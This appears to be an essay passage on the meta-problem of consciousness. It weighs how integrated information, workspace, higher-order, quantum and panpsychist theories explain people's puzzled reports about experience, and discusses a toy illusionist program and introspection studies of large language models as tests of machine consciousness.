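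Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is harder to defend in this way. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it has integrated information, or phi, which is roughly a measure of how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Chalmers points out that, on this theory, every system with high phi could be simulated by a system that carries out the same computation with a phi of zero. The simulation would say that it was conscious and that its consciousness was hard to explain. He also sees no reason why a system with very high phi should be more likely to say these things than one with moderate phi.

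A defender could try the reply about petrol, but Chalmers finds it far from obvious that phi causes reports even in systems that have it. Phi depends partly on what a system would do in situations that never arise, including what its silent neurons would have done if they had fired. It is hard to see how these possibilities could move Anna's lips.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed a similar point into the "unfolding argument". For any network with feedback, one can build a network without feedback that gives the same responses, so no experiment that relies on people's responses could show that integration matters. Defenders of the theory answered that scientists needn't rely only on responses. According to *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021), the "hottest debate" about how to test such theories is whether they need first-person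 data containing information missing from people's reports. Anna may have such data, but she can't tell a scientist about them without making a report, and the simulation would make the same report.

In *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, McQueen (2018) calls the theory promising but finds several problems with its axioms and postulates. The theory also implies that some flat grids of identical logic gates would be highly conscious. Such a grid cannot judge anything, so it has integration without reports, the reverse of the simulation. The difficulty would remain if the theory were combined with illusionism, because phi would then have to help explain why people think they are conscious.

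None of this refutes integrated information theory, as Chalmers acknowledges. Its defenders could accept that consciousness and reports are only loosely connected. They would then need another reason to trust what people say about their experiences, including the features of experience that the theory starts from.

### Theories based on availability or higher-order thought

According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Fred Dretske and other philosophers have proposed related theories in which a conscious state represents the world and is ready to guide reasoning and action. Chalmers thinks these theories can at least begin to meet the challenge, because it is plausible that people can report only information that is globally available. In a 1995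 commentary, he argued that experience goes together with direct availability for global control.

*Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness* raises a difficulty even for this first step. It argues that workspace theories, integrated information theory and one type of higher-order theory all require conscious processes to have a certain causal pattern that isn't needed for those processes to have their effects. Workspace theories, for example, require information to be widely available, but Anna's speech system can report a tomato as long as information about the tomato reaches it, whether or not other systems receive the information too. A workspace theorist could answer that the brain has no separate route to speech, so in people information reaches the speech system by being made widely available.

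Even so, availability explains ordinary reports better than expressions of puzzlement about experience. If information about a tomato's colour reaches Anna's speech system, we can see why she says that the tomato is red, but not why she says that her experience of red couldn't be in her brain. Dennett (2001) offers part of an answer. On his view, processes in the brain compete, and some cross thresholds that lead to strikingly different consequences, but there is no single summit where things become conscious. He thinks these differences best account for our intuitions about which mental events are conscious. This could explain why Anna counts her toothache as conscious but not the constant adjustments that keep her balanced, though it doesn't explain why the toothache puzzles her.

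Dennett wants to add an answer to what he calls the "hard question" of what happens after something becomes conscious. Closer To Truth quotes him as saying that Chalmers underestimates the possibility that answering it will make both the hard problem and the meta-problem "evaporate". A full answer would include whatever leads Anna to make her puzzled remarks. But then the workspace would only supply information to other systems, and those systems would explain most of her puzzlement.

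Higher-order thought theories seem better suited to the task, because they involve thoughts about one's own mind. On David Rosenthal's version, Anna's pain is conscious if she has a suitable thought that she is in pain. But Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2000 that this doesn't explain why she would report the pain as *conscious*. Her thought is about the pain but doesn't represent it as an object of thought. To judge that her pain is conscious, she would apparently need another thought about the first one.

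Rosenthal can accept this, because he holds that people have these third-level thoughts when they introspect. That answers Goldman's point about how Anna can report that her pain is conscious, but it doesn't explain why she finds it puzzling. She can also think about her belief that Paris is in France, and think about that thought, without being puzzled by either.

Chalmers describes a variant that starts from the meta-problem. It holds that a state is conscious if a thought represents it as having a simple quality or standing in a simple relation. This meets the challenge more directly, because the same thoughts make a state conscious and make it seem hard to explain. But on this version, a cat without such thoughts would feel nothing. A second version therefore requires only that a state be disposed to cause these thoughts, which brings it close to Chalmers's own search for the property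 F. The main remaining question is then what F might be.

### Quantum theories, panpsychism and analytic functionalism

Some physicists and philosophers connect consciousness with the collapse of the wave function. In quantum mechanics, the wave function describes many possible outcomes, or branches, and on some interpretations a collapse selects one of them. If Anna says "I am conscious" in the branch the collapse selects, she arguably says it in many of the others too. Chalmers therefore suspects that something before the collapse explains her words.

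Defenders could reply that nobody says anything until a collapse has made one branch real. On their view, though, collapse plays the same role in everything that happens, including the boiling of a kettle. Roger Penrose could give a more specific reply, because he thinks that collapse follows a law no computer could simulate and that mathematicians' understanding depends on it. If he is right, collapse affects which judgments people make, but he would still have to show that it affects their judgments about consciousness.

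Panpsychists already have to explain how the tiny experiences of particles could combine into Anna's experience of a toothache. Chalmers adds that they must explain how the combined experience helps produce her reports. It isn't enough for each particle's experience to affect that particle, because no particle has a toothache. The most developed attempt at such an explanation is Mørch's view that experiences have their effects because of how they feel, but it also depends on solving the combination problem.

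Galen Strawson, who has defended panpsychism, offers a different diagnosis of the reports. In a 2019 commentary quoted by Closer To Truth, he argues that people think consciousness can't be physical because they think they know more about the physical than they do. Physics gives us equations but doesn't describe what matter is like in itself. Chalmers agrees that this explains part of the apparent gap. But he thinks the central intuition is that explaining what the brain does wouldn't explain experience, and learning more about the nature of matter wouldn't remove that intuition. Strawson's diagnosis also doesn't explain why people find it easier to think of background beliefs as physical than consciousness, since they know just as little about the matter involved in those beliefs.

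Chalmers thinks that analytic functionalism has an especially hard time meeting the challenge. David Armstrong and others held that our *concepts* of mental states are concepts of causal roles. On this view, "pain" means roughly "a state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance". Nagel objected in 1970, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that this made it "a complete mystery" that anyone should worry about whether other people have minds. If Armstrong were right, Anna could see Ben wince after burning his hand and wonder whether he was pretending, but she would have nothing left to wonder about once she had learned how his brain worked. In fact, people can know that somebody has all the usual causes and effects of pain and still ask whether he feels it.

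The same objection applies to the hard problem. If analytic functionalism were true, the question of why pain feels like something would be a complicated question about causes and effects, and it should bother us no more than the easy problems do. An analytic functionalist could reply that people often fail to see what their own concepts imply. A child may understand "uncle" and still be surprised that a baby can be one. But a short explanation ends the child's surprise, while many philosophers have studied Armstrong's analysis for years without accepting it. Armstrong used the comparison with the headless woman to explain this resistance, but the comparison has the weaknesses described earlier.

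### Explaining presentation and revelation

A theory may explain why people report their experiences without explaining why those experiences seem directly present and fully revealed. Integrated information theory does no better on this narrower test than on the general one. Its defenders could say that pain seems present because an integrated system exists for itself and not only for an observer. But the simulation without integration would also report that its pain seemed present.

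Workspace theories can explain part of the sense of presentation. Once information is available to Anna's reasoning and speech, she can use it without working out where it came from. But the same is true of the thought that Paris is in France while she is thinking it. Availability also gives her no reason to think she knows the whole nature of what she feels. On Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order thought must not seem to its owner to come from inference, which fits the impression of directness. But such a thought can leave out the nerve cells without representing them as absent, so the theory needs something more to explain revelation.

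This failure counts less against the theories than a failure to explain any reports would. A workspace theorist could combine the workspace with a separate account of introspection, such as Kammerer's or Schwarz's. Graziano encourages such combinations. He argues that any working theory of consciousness almost certainly needs some element of illusionism, because the brain's internal models are never fully accurate. He treats illusionism as a framework for building specific theories, and proposes six of them.

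Kammerer's module, however, responds to sensory states that don't depend on what a person believes. Some of these states may never reach the workspace, and a thought that does reach it may not be one of them. A theorist who combines the two accounts has to say which of these states and thoughts are conscious, and whether the workspace or the module determines this. Otherwise the account of introspection would explain the sense of acquaintance by itself, and the workspace would be an unrelated addition.

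The best-known recent experiment on theories of consciousness did not address this question. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included defenders of both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, published in *Nature* the results of a test that both sides had agreed on in advance. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing.

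These results bear on where and when the brain carries information about what a person sees. Participants pressed a button when they saw certain target pictures, but nobody asked them whether their experiences seemed directly present or whether they could be mistaken about having them. The researchers also included pictures irrelevant to the task, to separate the brain activity that goes with seeing from the activity that goes with responding. That separation makes sense in a search for the basis of consciousness, but it makes the experiment poorly suited to the meta-problem challenge, which is about how the activity that goes with seeing leads to judgments.

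To test a theory against the challenge, researchers would have to change M and see whether people's judgments about their experiences change with it. For example, they could make a picture more or less available to a person's memory and reasoning while she still sees it, and ask her each time whether she might only seem to be having the experience. Workspace theory would pass if her answers changed with the picture's availability and not just with its clarity.

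### Whether we could tell which explanation is true

White doubts that work of this kind will make the hard problem any easier. He distinguishes three positions: that consciousness exists and is not physical, that it exists and is physical, and that it doesn't exist. People who hold any of these positions can accept the same account of Anna's introspective model and add their own view of where, if anywhere, consciousness occurs. So when she says that her pain couldn't be physical, we can't tell which of the resulting accounts is true of her without settling which position is correct. White thinks we may be unable to tell in our own case either.

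Chalmers hoped to narrow the choice by setting aside weak illusionism, because it leaves the hard problem unsolved. White replies that an account could be right about why people make their reports even if it doesn't explain why a brain state is an experience. He adds that physicalists can use the phenomenal concept strategy to explain why there seems to be a gap. E. Diaz-Leon, in an abstract on PhilArchive, also argues that this strategy can in principle solve the meta-problem. Frankish had complained that nothing deserving the name "phenomenal" remains once physicalists have denied that experiences are private and indescribable. White suggests that physicalists can use the word for whatever quality the dualist is attending to, and say that the dualist is wrong about what that quality is like.

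White is probably right that no experiment could settle which of the three positions is correct just by explaining what people say. But the meta-problem challenge can still help scientists choose between theories within a position. For example, a dualist and a physicalist could agree that Anna's judgments depend on the workspace and not on integration, and both would then have a reason to prefer the workspace as the basis of consciousness. White says in a note that his criticism applies only if "significant light" on the hard problem means ruling out one of the three positions, and that Chalmers may mean something weaker.

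The challenge could also create some difficulty for realism itself. If scientists found out how people come to make these judgments, and no proposed basis of consciousness played any part in the process, realists would have to look for another candidate or accept that the basis of experience has little to do with what people say about it. Strong illusionists would not face this choice, since they don't think there is anything for M to be the basis of.

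### A program that finds colours hard to describe

Chalmers suggests testing solutions to the meta-problem by programming them. If a program with the proposed mechanisms made reports like ours, those mechanisms would be candidates for explaining ours. In 2018 he knew of only one attempt, a small program that Buck Shlegeris wrote to combine ideas from Chalmers and Kammerer. Muehlhauser (2017) describes it in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*.

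The program "experiences" a colour when a user gives it a number from 0 to 255. The numbers form a circle, so 255 is next to 0. The program stores each number in its memory, but the part that answers questions receives only the differences between the numbers, along with a set of logical axioms. It uses a theorem prover called Z3 to work out what follows. Z3 answers "yes" if a statement must be true and "no" if it must be false. If the axioms allow both, the program reports that the answer is unknown.

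Suppose the program has been shown colours 20, 21 and 120. It can report that the first is more like the second than the third, because it has access to the differences, which are 1 and 100. But if someone asks whether the first colour was 20, it answers "I don't know." It judges that each colour has a definite value, but it can't report the value. Muehlhauser likens this to our inability to say what red is like except by comparing it with other colours.

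The program also judges that two individuals might see the same hue differently. If another program's colours were all shifted by 50, the differences between those colours would stay the same, so the axioms don't rule this out. Third, the program judges that it can be wrong about the world but can't have an illusion of its own experience. This follows from the definition of an illusion in Kammerer's 2016 theory, which Shlegeris wrote into the axioms.

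These judgments bear only a limited resemblance to three familiar intuitions about consciousness. The program never generates a question on its own, and nothing in it corresponds to the contrast between experiences and background beliefs. It also lacks anything like the sense of revelation. People often feel that they know exactly what red is like but can't put it into words, whereas the program's output states that it doesn't know which colour it saw.

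Some of these limits come from the logic that Z3 uses. Shlegeris explains that this logic can't represent a belief that someone holds by default but would give up after hearing an argument. For example, most people assume that others see colours as they do until somebody suggests that they might not. He also had no direct way to express Armstrong's step from not perceiving that something is physical to perceiving that it isn't. Muehlhauser had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify it in an interesting way about one time in five. After the project, he lowered that estimate and decided not to continue the work.

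### Puzzlement as a test of machine consciousness

Several people have proposed treating puzzlement about consciousness as evidence that a machine is conscious. Aaron Sloman described a Turing test for "robot philosophers" in 2007, and Victor Argonov later proposed a test of his own, as did Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner together. Such tests are appealing because puzzlement seems to require something to be puzzled about. Chalmers points out, however, that Shlegeris's program already makes some of the relevant judgments, and it is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. If more sophisticated programs follow the same pattern, he says, we should be cautious about these tests. The website Reducing Suffering links to another short program, which illustrates how a machine could come to think there is something it is like to be it when it cannot introspect the source of that thought.

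This caution is compatible with the meta-problem challenge. According to the challenge, if a creature is conscious, the basis of its consciousness should help to produce its reports. It doesn't follow that anything that makes such reports has that basis. Similarly, barking from a house doesn't show that a dog lives there, because it could be a recording. The caution also fits Chalmers's view in 1990 that a machine with the same functional organisation as a person would be conscious, because a program that reproduces three judgments has almost none of that organisation.

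Computational models could also count against theories. The Brains Blog's *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023) argues that if a computer model reproduces everything a theory considers relevant, that theory has failed to say what consciousness is. Modellers can then add phenomena that rival theories emphasise, such as people's failure to notice things they aren't attending to, and try to rule those theories out as well. Problem intuitions would be an obvious addition. But the method assumes that the model isn't conscious. A workspace theorist may reply that a computer with a genuine workspace is conscious, and the model alone can't refute that reply.

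Tests based on reports are even less reliable for large language models, because these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, diaries and centuries of philosophy about the mind. A model can produce the sentence "no description of the brain captures what red is like" simply because people have often written things like it. If people wrote such things because of their own experiences, then the consciousness that helps explain the model's output is theirs. Developers also train models to answer questions about themselves in particular ways, so a model's denial that it is conscious may be no more informative than a claim that it is.

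Argonov anticipated this problem, as did Schneider and Turner. Their tests apply only to machines that haven't learned from people how to talk about consciousness. One could try to remove such talk from a language model's training data, but deleting every passage that uses the word "consciousness" would not be enough, because people also express problem intuitions without using the word. For example, a novelist expresses one by describing a widow's grief as something nobody else could know.

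Other researchers have asked whether models' reports about themselves depend on what is happening inside them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), first identified patterns of internal activity that went with particular concepts. He then inserted one of these patterns while a model was working and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, the model Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Imitation of human text can't fully explain this result, because the text doesn't reveal which pattern he inserted. But detecting a concept doesn't establish a sense of acquaintance with it, since people can detect their own beliefs without having a sense of acquaintance with them.

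Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt studied claims about experience more directly in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). They told models from several companies to keep attending to their own processing, and most of the models then described having experiences, which they rarely did in the comparison conditions. In one model, the researchers also adjusted internal features associated with deception and role-play. Suppressing these features made claims of experience more common, and strengthening them made the claims rarer.

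This is evidence that the model wasn't simply playing a part when it claimed to have experiences, but it doesn't show that the claims were true. A model that becomes less inclined to imitate deception may become more inclined to imitate sincere human writing, and people who write sincerely about their inner lives nearly always write as conscious beings. The instruction to attend to the model's own processing may have a similar effect, because it resembles the instructions in books on meditation.

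A stronger test would look at how a model comes to make its claims. Researchers could check whether it treats its current inputs differently from facts it has learned, for instance whether it more readily accepts that it is wrong about Paris than that it only seems to be receiving an image. They could then look for a mechanism behind the difference, such as signals that the model treats as certain, and see whether disabling that mechanism removes the difference. If so, the model would have something like the mechanism that Schwarz proposes for people, and its reports would not merely repeat human writing. White's objection would still apply, because a realist can accept that experiences help to produce our own puzzled reports while holding that purely physical processes produce a machine's reports.
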